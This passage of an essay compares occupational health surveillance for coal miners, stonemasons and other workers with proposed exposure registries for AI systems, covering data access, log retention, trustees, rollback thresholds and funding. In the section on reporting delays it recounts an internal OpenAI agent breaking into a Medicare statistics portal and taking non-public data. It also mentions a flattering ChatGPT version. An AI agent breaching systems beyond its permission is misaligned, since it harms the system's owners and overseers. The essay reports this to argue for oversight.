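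It is unclear whether the rule would cover the logs in Case A. Its definition of a harmful physical agent includes repetitive motion if, for example, the employer knows of testing that has shown a health hazard, so a record of 4,370 items lifted in a week could plausibly count as an exposure record. But the definition covers only chemical, biological and physical hazards, and an automated warning for slow work is none of these. A worker might therefore have a right to see how much she lifted but not how many warnings she received.

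The software firm might also call its method of setting targets a trade secret. Under the rule's sensible compromise for chemicals, an employer may withhold the name of a secret ingredient but must disclose its known properties and effects, and must reveal the name to health professionals and workers under certain conditions. The firm could similarly keep its code secret but disclose the version, the targets and the dates.

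### Keeping results from the employer

Zambian miners had good reason to hide tuberculosis from their employers. A 1999 law, originally meant to control infection, permanently barred anyone diagnosed with the disease from working in a mine. *Zambia Assessment of Tuberculosis (TB) and HIV in the Mines (ZATHIM)* (Podewils, Long and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,792 current and former mineworkers in 2017 and 2018. Among those who answered the question, 70.9% knew that tuberculosis would bar them from mine work, although only 41.0% of the whole sample knew that the ban was permanent. In the survey, 76.9% said they would not tell their supervisor if they had the disease, but 73.8% said they would tell their spouse.

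Almost all the miners (96.2%) said they would seek diagnosis and treatment if they suspected tuberculosis, and two-thirds preferred to be treated at public clinics. But in group discussions, many said they feared that a mine-run clinic would cost them their jobs. One man distrusted his hospital because, he said, its new online system let the human resources officer see what drugs he had been given. Health workers complained that miners often gave inaccurate contact details, which a registry could not use to find the same people again in ten years.

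Podewils and colleagues recruited volunteers, and some mining companies would not take part, so the percentages may not hold for all Zambian miners. Unlike a worn shoulder, tuberculosis can spread to coworkers, so a supervisor has some reason to want to know about it. The main reason for the fear was the ban, which a discreet clinic would not have removed. The government was repealing the ban when the study came out.

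American miners with black lung face no such ban, but some still avoid screening. Hall and colleagues list fear for their jobs among the reasons miners miss X-rays, even though NIOSH does not send the results to employers. Layoffs brought miners into the clinics NPR surveyed, which also suggests this fear, since someone who has already lost his job has less to fear from a diagnosis. Neither source measured how many miners avoid screening for this reason.

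In Case A, confidential medical files would protect workers less than they protect stonemasons, because the employer also has the usage log. If a picker's speed drops by a tenth every afternoon for three weeks, a manager can guess that the picker is in pain. An agreement with the union would therefore have to forbid managers from using the log to look for illness.

Group results can also reveal an individual's condition. Suppose the clinic tells the employer that 14 of the 40 pickers on a night shift have lasting shoulder trouble. One picker leaves, nobody else's condition changes, and the next month's report gives 13 of 39. The manager can work out that the picker who left had a bad shoulder. Removing names, as the access rule requires, would not prevent this, so the clinic would also have to report less often, round its figures and leave out small groups.

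### Conversations that only the provider can see

An employer may learn too much from a worker's records, but a chatbot user's doctor may learn nothing about the user's conversations. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to eliminate chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors heard about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

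DeVerna and colleagues argue that no record of harm from a chatbot's health advice exists outside the platform. A doctor's advice goes into a chart, and a harmful drug leads to an adverse event report, but only the company can see what its chatbot told someone. The user may not notice a mistake, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. A man whose chatbot wrongly tells him that a symptom is harmless may never connect that answer with a late diagnosis. DeVerna and colleagues therefore want users to have a right to their own health conversations, a reporting system like the one for drugs, and continuing access for independent researchers.

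Their claim is too strong if taken literally, because Danish psychiatric staff wrote about chatbots in patients' notes, and Moore and colleagues obtained users' chat logs. But those records exist because a clinician thought the chatbot worth mentioning or a user had kept the conversation. Only the provider has something close to a complete exposure record for a whole group of users, both harmed and unharmed.

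### What users can obtain

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally within a month. A user in Case B could request her conversations and give them to a doctor or a registry. The right is broader than the American access rule and also covers people who never chose to use a system, so European warehouse workers could ask for the targets and warnings that software had issued to them.

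A company can only hand over records it still has. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a chat that a user deletes from ChatGPT disappears from the account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless there is a legal or security reason to keep it. If a teenager deleted a frightening conversation and then spent six weeks in hospital, it would be too late to request a copy after coming home.

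Patients have a legal right to see what their clinicians write about them, but DeVerna and colleagues found no equivalent rule for health advice from AI. Shared accounts also complicate access. If two sisters in Case B use the same account, a copy of its data would show each of them what the other had confided.

### What researchers can obtain

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply.

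The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a company's data. They must show that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain why they need the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. Researchers can ask for, for example, the content that individual users have seen, how those users responded to it, and the results of tests of new features. Commercial sensitivity can lead to stricter conditions, but it is not an automatic reason to refuse. Researchers can analyse very sensitive data in a secure environment run by the company or a third party, without taking the data away.

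Researchers who want personal data must also comply with the GDPR. A formal impact assessment is mandatory if the work is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

Records of what individual users saw over time are close to what an exposure registry needs, but researchers may not be able to get them for ChatGPT conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Conversations that don't use search may therefore fall outside it. The chat function could arguably count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, which would strengthen researchers' claim to its data, but this was unresolved as of September. Article 40 also lets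 researchers who have not been vetted use publicly accessible data, but that does not include private conversations.

A legal right may not be enough, since DeVerna and colleagues report that the platforms already covered have fallen well short of what the law requires. Article 40 also would not cover either invented deployment. Even if all 5 million users in Case B lived in the EU, they would be a ninth of the threshold, and the scheduling software in Case A is neither an online platform nor a search engine.

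### Keeping the logs or deleting them

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles and later sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, declined to make OpenAI keep everything. But in May she ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

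The order overrode what OpenAI had told its users about deletion. It affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the versions for large companies and universities. OpenAI moved the logs to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The duty to add new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of the logs already in the store, which could include chats that users had deleted, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

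The newspapers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million out of tens of billions, then proposed to hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that decision in January 2026. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them adequately protected by the sampling, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. In March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

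In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, redacted the sample it was ordered to produce so heavily that it was unusable, and misled the court about its ability to search its logs. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order and that it removed or masked private information to protect users.

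None of this helped anyone study health. The store covers April to September 2025, so it may include conversations with the flattering version of ChatGPT released that April, but OpenAI is allowed to use it only to meet legal obligations. Even with names attached, the sample would be little use for following people over time, because it contains roughly one conversation in 2,000. A person with 500 conversations would have, on average, 0.25 conversations in it.

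A registry could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on terms with volunteers beforehand. It would keep only the weekly exposure summaries, so the provider could delete the conversations on its usual schedule. The program that writes the summaries would have to run promptly, because people may delete the conversations that upset them most, which would make the worst weeks look calm. But someone who deletes a chat may want every trace of it gone. The consent form should state whether the summary is kept after a chat is deleted, and volunteers should be able to erase the summary too. The registry would then mark the week as erased so that researchers don't mistake it for a week without use.

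### Why totals are not enough

A provider could try to avoid the privacy problem by releasing only totals. Software can sort millions of conversations by topic without anyone reading them. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and leaves out groups that are too small. Such a system could show that conversations about loneliness increased after an update, but not what later happened to the people who had them.

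Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 100 of them heavily, and 50 of the 1,000 later enter a psychiatric hospital. The provider publishes the number of heavy users, and the hospitals publish the number of admissions. Both rows of this table fit those totals:

| | Heavy users admitted | Other users admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use makes no difference | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Heavy users are at much higher risk | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |

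To find out which row is true, someone has to match each person's chatbot use with their hospital record. That requires a name or a code, which the totals don't contain. After the matching, researchers need only the finished table, without the identities. But if the provider removes the identities before the matching, nobody can match the records later.

### Who should hold the key

Someone therefore has to hold the key that links names to exposure and health records. The holder could be the provider, a regulator, or an independent trustee, such as a university or health institute, with a legal duty to the people in the registry.

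| | Provider | Regulator | Independent trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No new copy of the conversations, but the company learns about users' health | Users may fear that the state will use the records against them | Needs names and summaries, but not conversations |
| Breach risk | One theft could expose names, chats and diagnoses | One theft could expose the users of many firms | A new target, but without the chats |
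| Independence | Poor, because the findings may hurt the business | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Good, if the funder cannot control the results |
| Usefulness | Complete logs, but no health records | Can compel companies if the law allows it | Can link logs and health records with consent, but depends on the provider for data |

The provider would be the simplest choice but also the hardest to trust, because it would be judging its own product. The accusations in the copyright case show that outsiders can spend years arguing with a company about what its logs contain and whether it can search them. A company can also be sold or go bankrupt, leaving its users' diagnoses with an owner they could hardly have foreseen.

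NIOSH is an encouraging precedent for having a public body keep the records, although the 2025 shutdown of its coal programme shows that public custody does not guarantee that the work will continue. A year of someone's conversations with an AI is far more revealing than a chest X-ray, and many people would refuse to let a government agency hold it.

A trustee looks like the best choice for Case B. The firm would send it weekly summaries labelled with code numbers. The trustee would hold the names, the questionnaires and the links to hospital records, but never the conversations. A thief would have to break into both organisations to connect a diagnosis with a conversation. Researchers would work in the trustee's secure environment and take away only tables.

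Under this arrangement, the trustee can't tell whether the firm's summaries are accurate. It could test them by opening accounts, holding scripted conversations with the chatbot and checking that the summaries counted those conversations correctly. A regulator with the power to inspect the firm would still be needed in case the firm withheld data.

In Case A, an outside clinic could be the trustee. The employer would send the clinic each worker's targets and lifting records, and the clinic would send back only group results and whatever an individual worker agreed to share. The union could check the exposure records, as it can under the American access rule.

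A trustee would also need protection against court orders to disclose the records. In the United States, health researchers can obtain a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose identifiable data in a lawsuit without the person's consent. The firm's ordinary chat logs would have no such protection, so lawyers could still obtain any that it kept after making the summaries.

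## Acting on what the follow-up finds

A clinic can detect black lung early and keep the result confidential, yet the miner may still go back to the same dust. Over the past five years, the federal coal programme screened 280 veteran underground miners in central Appalachia and found black lung in 91 of them, according to Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026). Nearly a third had the disease, about the same share as among long-serving miners in the early 1970s. The sample is small and the miners chose to attend, but the programme has clearly not ended black lung in the region.

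Surveillance protects people only if someone acts on the findings, by telling the affected person, reducing that person's exposure, or changing the rules for everyone exposed.

### The right to a less dusty job

American coal miners with black lung have a legal right to work in cleaner air. This right is called the Part 90 option, after the part of the federal mining code that contains it. A working miner qualifies if NIOSH finds evidence of the disease, usually an X-ray graded 1/0 or higher. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Part 90 option; notice of eligibility; exercise of option*, entitles the miner to written notice of eligibility and forbids the mine operator from demanding the medical results.

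To use the right, the miner sends a form to MSHA, which notifies the operator. After 20 days, eCFR's *Respirable dust standard* limits the dust in the air the miner breathes to an average of 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre in each shift, compared with the general coal mine limit of 1.5. The operator can improve the ventilation where the miner works or transfer the miner, normally to an existing job at the same mine and on the same shift.

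MSHA's *Part 90 for Coal Miners* explains that a miner's regular pay cannot fall when he moves to a new job under Part 90. He can give up his Part 90 right and reclaim it as often as he likes. Under 30 CFR 90.103, he also receives any wage increases that come with the new job. He loses the pay guarantee if he later changes jobs again because he prefers another one.

Reynolds, Halldin and colleagues report in *Coal miner participation in a job transfer program* that only 509 of 3,547 eligible miners (14.4%) used their right to a job transfer between 1986 and 2016. The share was 32.8% in Utah but 8.9% in Virginia, one of the three states with the most black lung. Half of those who used the right did so within about two months of their diagnosis, but one waited almost 30 years.

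Nobody has established why the others stayed where they were. NIOSH and MSHA were surveying miners about this in the 1980s, but Reynolds and colleagues knew of no published results. Earlier writers suggested that miners feared reprisals, misunderstood the right, doubted that a transfer would help or did not want to draw attention to themselves. Attention is hard to avoid because only miners with black lung qualify, so requesting a transfer reveals the diagnosis even though the operator is not allowed to ask for the X-ray.

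Publicity seems to help a little. Tate reports in *More Miners Opt Into MSHA Program To Reduce Silica Dust Exposure* that MSHA set out to encourage more miners to take part, and that 34 signed up in a year, compared with seven the year before.

It is unclear how much a transfer protects the lungs. *Pneumoconiosis progression patterns in US coal miner participants* (Hall, Blackley and colleagues, 2020) compared X-rays from before and after the transfer for 149 miners. The disease had progressed in 48 of them (32%). Of the 123 who transferred before their X-rays reached grade 2/1, a moderately advanced stage, five later developed the severe form. Of the 26 who transferred later, 12 had the severe form by their last X-ray, and nine of those had it before they transferred.

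These figures support moving miners early, but the study did not include miners who stayed in the dust, so it cannot show what effect moving had. The X-rays of 79 miners appeared to improve. Scars do not heal in this way, so part of the apparent change probably comes from doctors reading the films differently.

Many miners are offered a transfer too late or not at all. Between 2006 and 2018, the government offered transfers to 1,674 miners and awarded total disability benefits to 10,019 retired miners, about six times as many.

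The right also depends on having staff to process the form. Harry Wiley, a West Virginia miner with early black lung, applied to NIOSH for a transfer and never received a reply, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung*. The government had dismissed the programme's staff in April 2025. Wiley sued, and in May Judge Irene Berger found a clear case of irreparable harm and ordered the government to reinstate the staff.

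### Removal rules for beryllium and lead

OSHA's beryllium standard gives workers more choice but less lasting pay protection. The choice is open to workers who are sensitised to beryllium or have the lung disease it causes, and whose jobs expose them at or above the standard's action level. They can move to a job below that level or stay and wear a respirator. If they move, the employer must maintain their base earnings and seniority for six months. If no comparable job is available, the employer must keep paying them until one is, for up to six months.

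The doctor needs the worker's written permission to recommend removal to the employer. This protects privacy, but a worker who wants to be moved has to reveal the problem to the employer, as a coal miner does. Six months of guaranteed pay is also short for someone who may have to avoid beryllium permanently.

Lead rules make removal mandatory. In Michigan, according to Michigan State University, an employer must remove a worker from lead exposure if a blood test shows at least 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre, or if three consecutive results are above 20. The worker may return only when the level is below 15. The gap between the removal and return thresholds prevents someone from returning at 29 and having to leave again a week later. A return threshold makes sense for lead because the level in the blood falls after exposure stops, whereas lung scarring is permanent.

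MSHA considered and rejected compulsory transfers for coal miners in 1980. Compulsion would have moved many more miners out of the dust, but it might also have led some to avoid X-rays, just as Zambia's ban gave miners a reason to hide tuberculosis. Guaranteed pay makes compulsory removal less frightening, but a miner who likes his job or his crew may still prefer not to know whether he is sick.

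### Telling people about past exposure

Some people learn of a hazard only after it is gone. A chemical plant in Augusta, Georgia, made beta-naphthylamine, a dye chemical that causes bladder cancer, until 1972 and never warned its workers. In the early 1980s NIOSH wrote to 1,094 current and former employees and offered them free screening, and 655 took part.

More than ten years later, Needleman and Connally (2003), in *Long-Term Impact of Worker Notification*, interviewed 70 of the men who had come for screening. Of these, 96% were glad to have been notified, and 91% had not known about the danger before. However, most had not kept up the yearly bladder tests that NIOSH recommended. Almost half still often thought about the chemical and bladder cancer, and about a third said it was almost always on their minds.

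The 96% may be too favourable, because the interviews left out people who had died, moved away or never come for screening. The programme ended in 1984, and one worker complained that NIOSH had "just dropped" it. Needleman and Connally recommend giving periodic reminders and informing families and local services as well as the workers.

Notification can also cause needless distress. *CT scan screening is associated with increased distress* reports a long-term rise in distress among people exposed to asbestos who had CT scans. The rise was largest in those with pleural plaques, thickened patches on the lining of the lungs that have no clinical consequences, but distress rose slightly even after normal scans. *Effects of informing workers of their health risks* (1988) compared 133 workers who knew about a toxic exposure with 137 in similar conditions who did not. The informed workers reported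 more health problems, perhaps because they paid more attention to their symptoms.

The benefits are clearest where doctors can act on the information. *Lung cancer screening in occupational settings*, a review, cites an Italian study in which CT screening reduced mortality among workers exposed to asbestos. A letter should therefore offer a useful next step if there is one, and say so if there isn't. The men in Augusta would probably have objected to having the letter withheld, even though that would have spared people distress.

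### California's rules for countertop shops

Warning stonemasons about silica does little good if they have to keep cutting the same stone. The cases that California's health department found among countertop workers prompted the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to pass an emergency regulation in 2023, which it made permanent in early 2025. Later that year, Senate Bill 20 wrote the rules into state law and expanded the health department's role in finding cases and educating workers.

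The rules proved hard to enforce. Heinzerling and colleagues report that in 2024 Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, could inspect only 85 of more than 1,300 countertop shops. At that pace, it would take 15 years to visit each shop once. Of the 85 shops inspected, 95% were breaking safety regulations, though the other shops may have been better if inspectors went to the worst ones first.

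Inspectors do not have a complete list of shops to visit. According to CDPH's *Countertop Fabrication Operations in California*, health department staff compile their list from a commercial business database and internet searches. Ventilation and water-based tools are expensive, and workers can breathe too much dust even in shops with the recommended controls.

In May 2026 the board granted a petition from an association of occupational physicians to ban the fabrication and installation of engineered stone with more than 1% crystalline silica. It directed Cal/OSHA to begin emergency rulemaking, more than seven years after the state's first known case of silicosis linked to engineered stone. Australia had already banned engineered stone in 2024, and manufacturers responded with products made of amorphous silica, which carries a much lower risk of silicosis. A ban should be easier to enforce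 than a dust limit, because an inspector can check what a supplier sells without measuring the air in every shop.

### Three months before a warning

California's health department could press for new rules because it knew about the cases. With AI, the company that runs a system often learns of a problem first and may have no duty to tell anyone.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.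 Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The 83-day delay mattered because Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too.

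OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies could choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that makes reporting compulsory.

A reporting deadline alone would have solved only part of the problem. If the 15-day limit in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But 54 days had already passed before OpenAI documented the breach. A useful rule would therefore also require companies to check promptly for incidents, and it would name an office that reads reports day and night.

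A registry would need its own duty to report harm that builds up slowly. If the trustee for Case B, the invented companion chatbot, found that users were getting worse after an update, it should have to tell the regulator and the firm within days, without waiting to publish a paper.

### Changing the software

The three responses all have equivalents for AI, although what follows is a proposal, not established practice. The biggest difference is speed, because a provider that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. No one can remove the dust from a miner's lungs, and California could not refit 1,300 workshops overnight. In occupational health, a ban usually comes after years of weaker measures, but an AI provider could withdraw a suspect version first and investigate afterwards.

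A rollback does not help people who have already been harmed, and a provider cannot recall copies that people have downloaded to their own machines. The old version may also have its own faults. Because the next version may bring the same problem back, a regulator might do better to restrict a specific behavior, such as urging distressed users to stay online, than to ban a single version.

Changing exposure one person at a time would be slower than lowering the maximum for everyone, and would probably reach few people. Suppose 1,800 of the 20,000 workers (9%) in Case A, the invented warehouse system, have lasting shoulder trouble. If they used a right to a lower target as rarely as miners use Part 90, only about 260 would benefit. Lowering the maximum would reach all 1,800 and might prevent new cases.

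The individual right would still be worth having, because some workers need a lower target than their colleagues. To avoid the weakness of Part 90, the employer could grant the right for several reasons, including pregnancy, an old injury or a recent return from sick leave, so that a request would not reveal what the clinic had found.

In Case B, the equivalent of a less dusty job is a calmer setting of the chatbot, without romantic role-play or late-night conversations. But unlike a miner, who does not breathe the old dust at home after moving to a cleaner part of the mine, a teenager whose chatbot stops responding at midnight can open another one. Locking vulnerable users out could move their exposure to a product whose logs the registry cannot collect. A voluntary setting is less likely to drive them away, and a rule that covers all companion chatbots would leave them fewer alternatives.

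The employer in Case A could write to everyone who had worked under a harmful version, including those who had left, give the dates and offer an examination. The firm in Case B could show a notice in the app, but people who had closed their accounts could be reached only if they had given the trustee their contact details. In both cases, one message would not be enough if the advice were to have a yearly check.

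### Triggers for the two cases

The thresholds below are invented examples. Each response has a condition for ending it, as the lead rules do.

| Case and finding | Example threshold | Response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one worker | Pain on most days for a month and at least 20% less strength than at baseline | Clinic explains the result within a week; worker can have a 30% lower target at the same pay | When strength is within 10% of baseline and the worker wants to return |
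| A: one site | At least 20 new cases in a year and 1.5 times the rate at other sites | Clinic informs workers and the union and examines everyone on the same shifts; employer cuts the maximum target by 20% within two weeks | When the site has had an average rate for a year |
| A: a software version | Lasting shoulder trouble at least two percentage points more common in teams assigned to it by lot | Employer withdraws it everywhere and writes to everyone who worked under it | When a changed version passes the same test |
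| B: one volunteer in danger | Any report of current suicidal thoughts | Clinician contacts the volunteer the same day | When the clinician judges that the danger has passed |
| B: one volunteer getting worse | Marked worsening since baseline, confirmed by a clinician | Clinician explains the result and offers help with finding care and changing to the calmer setting | When the volunteer chooses |
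| B: a model version | 30% more cases of marked worsening in four weeks than among volunteers still on the old version | Firm restores the old version within two days and notifies everyone who used the new one | When a changed version passes the same test |

The threshold for rolling back a model version must balance the risk of rolling back harmless updates against the risk of missing harmful ones. Suppose the firm gives an update to a random half of the 10,000 volunteers, and 2% of volunteers would get markedly worse in four weeks anyway. Each half would then have about 100 cases if the update were harmless. About 3% of harmless updates would exceed the 30% threshold by chance, so a firm that updated its model every month would roll back a harmless version about once in two and a half years. With the same threshold, the firm would catch about 87% of updates that raised the true rate by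 half, to 3%.

If the firm insisted on a threshold of 50%, it would withdraw only about one harmless update in 400, but it would miss half of the updates that raised the rate by 50%. The trustee and the firm should agree on the threshold before the first update, because the firm pays for needless rollbacks, while users suffer when a harmful update stays in place. They should also agree on exceptions that don't wait four weeks for the count, such as a conversation that shows the new version encouraging a teenager to kill herself.

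## Paying for decades of follow-up

Finding out whether to make a single decision, such as lowering a work target or withdrawing a model version, takes years of examinations and record-keeping. Somebody has to pay for all of those years, including the ones in which nothing turns up.

### Who pays for workers

For silica exposure outside the mines, OSHA's standards require employers to provide medical examinations free to employees, which OSHA interprets as covering travel and wages for the time taken. For coal, federal mining regulations require mine operators to provide X-rays and breathing tests at no cost to the miner, while taxpayers pay for NIOSH to run the programme, classify the X-rays and send out its mobile unit. Michigan Public's *Coal miners' health care hit hard in job cuts to CDC* puts the number of miners entitled to free care under the programme at roughly 50,000. But no law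 requires anyone to pay for a coal miner's travel or lost hours, so a free X-ray can still cost him half a day's wages. Miners who want to move to a less dusty job can also send NIOSH medical evidence obtained outside the programme at their own expense.

A programme in Rwanda shows how an employer can help raise participation in screening by giving workers time to attend. In 2021 a mining company, Wolfram Mining and Processing, asked the charity Partners In Health to look for silicosis among its workers. *Implementation and Cost Analysis of a Novel Silicosis Case-Finding Program* (Tumusime, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme examined 1,032 people over 25 days and found signs of the disease on the X-rays of 95. The company helped workers attend during the working day, and the hospital was a short walk from the mines. About 90% took part without being paid to, compared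 with less than a third of American coal miners, though the 90% is a rough estimate because the number of workers at the sites was uncertain.

The examinations cost $37.49 a person, or about $407 for each case found. Staff accounted for $23.37 of the cost per person and the X-ray for only $6.36. These figures leave out the miners' working time and the time of American specialists who read the X-rays and breathing tests without pay.

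### The levy on coal

Once black lung disables a miner, the money comes from a different source. The company responsible is supposed to pay for his benefits and treatment. If no company can be held liable, or the liable one refuses to pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays. Congress created the fund under a 1977 law to move the cost from taxpayers to the coal industry. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fund supported 8,939 people and mine operators supported 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

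The fund's main income is a tax of $1.10 on each ton of coal from underground mines and $0.55 on each ton from surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the price. Exported coal is exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* explains that the tax has never raised enough, so the fund has borrowed the rest from the Treasury. In 2008 the government forgave $6.4 billion of the debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion. The fund was supposed to repay the refinanced debt from future surpluses, but coal production then fell.

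The fund's 2026 budget includes $115 million for benefits and $280 million for interest. The Department of Labor expects the tax to cover administration and 44% of benefits in 2027, but none of the interest. The fund will need about $4.2 billion in short-term loans that year, mostly to repay earlier short-term loans.

A large part of the problem is that a tax on this year's coal sales has to pay for lung scarring from coal that miners cut decades ago. If sales halve in between, the tax per ton has to double to cover the same costs. Brookings' *Black Lung Policy Brief* (2021) concluded that coal production was no longer a reliable source of revenue. The tax rate has also dropped more than once, and Congress made the present rate permanent only in 2022. Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that the fund's revenue rose from $180 million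 in 2022 to $295 million in 2023.

Companies also have reasons to resist paying. *There’s no excuse for not raising black lung benefits* (King, 2026), written for a campaign group, says coal companies often dispute whether a miner has black lung, how severe it is and whether they are liable. Some companies insure themselves, promising to pay future claims out of their own money, but if they go bankrupt, the fund can end up with the claims. The Labor Department now wants to loosen a 2024 rule on self-insurance. *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026) reports objections that this would let operators shed more of their liabilities.

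The debt has become an argument against raising benefits. Representative Hal Rogers of Kentucky has warned that taxpayers will have to pay, while King replies that the coal companies should. The sums in dispute can be small. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, puts the cost of one bill to reform the benefits system at $7.4 million a year, less than 3% of the interest the fund owes for 2026. It also projects a cost of $8.2 million a year for the coal industry to comply with the 2024 silica rule, which might have prevented some future claims.

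### The shutdown of 2025

Congress funds NIOSH's part of the coal surveillance programme directly rather than through the levy on coal. This protected it from the decline of coal but left it exposed to government decisions.

On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIOSH's parent department, sent dismissal notices to 90% of the institute's roughly 1,000 staff, according to AIHA's *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026). The 25 people in the unit that ran the coal programme immediately went on leave. ABC News reported that hundreds of X-rays lay unread, and Wyoming Public Media (2025) reported that the programme's public database went offline. According to Tate's report from the hearing, Scott Laney, who led the programme's research, later testified that nobody had custody of its records and specimens. A few months without examinations is bad for the miners who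 miss them, but losing 50 years of X-rays would have done everyone irreparable harm.

Harry Wiley, the miner who never received a reply to his transfer request, was a mine electrician with 38 years in the industry. According to his *Amended Complaint* (2025), he mailed the request with an X-ray in November 2024. NIOSH wrote back in December that an October 2023 CT scan showed no black lung. According to Coyne's *Judge orders NIOSH workers for coal miner health back to work*, Wiley testified that the letter never reached him and that he would have sent newer evidence if he had known. His trouble began before the cuts, but they removed his means of fixing it, because no one was there to answer his calls, examine him again or approve the transfer.

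Wiley sued HHS on 7 April. In early May the department recalled up to 40 employees, but only until 2 June, and some were soon back on leave. At a hearing on 7 May the government argued that the services had only been paused during a reorganisation. As evidence it offered a press release and a fact sheet, neither of which mentioned the programme.

On 13 May Judge Irene Berger issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She ordered HHS to cancel the dismissals in NIOSH's Respiratory Health Division and to continue the work without any "pause, stoppage or gap". HHS had 20 days to certify that it had complied.

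The ruling rested on HHS's legal duties. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wiley v. Kennedy*, federal mining law and its regulations require HHS to examine miners, read their X-rays and breathing tests, notify those who qualify for a transfer, run a mobile unit, certify B Readers and provide autopsies. Berger could compare these duties with what HHS was doing, which was almost nothing. Wiley could sue because he was one of the people the law was meant to protect. Congress had already approved the money, so the court did not have to find any.

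If the black lung screening programme had rested on a grant or an agency's own initiative, HHS could probably have ended it lawfully. The court order was still slow to take full effect. Tate's *NIOSH Director Tells Federal Judge That Black Lung Program Is Back* reports that the director certified on 2 June that 51 employees were back. But The Allegheny Front's *Despite court order, black lung screening program still not fully functional* found that in June the mobile X-ray unit was parked behind the office with no money to run it, and only two people were reading X-rays. The unit was still idle in July and returned to the road later in the year.

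Most other NIOSH staff had to wait until January 2026, when HHS revoked all the remaining notices. The coal programme had an eight-month head start, which suggests that the legal duty helped. But pressure from Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia may also explain it, since she had been pressing for the programme and announced the return of 100 workers hours before the ruling. Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for 2026, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*, although the administration had proposed cutting its funding by 80%. The court put the case on hold on 28 January at both sides' request.

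From March to May 2026, the mobile unit visited six states. NIOSH (2026) offered free X-rays and breathing tests to current and former miners, including contractors and surface miners.

A registry can also run out of money without anyone deciding to close it. Australia's registry of work-related lung disease started with 2.4 million Australian dollars, guaranteed only until the middle of 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *New registry an (overdue) breath of fresh air*. Ryan Hoy, a lung specialist who had campaigned for the registry, said it would be worthwhile only if the government extended the funding. Doctors are legally required to report silicosis, but that requirement does not fund the staff who analyse their reports.

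### When the public was exposed

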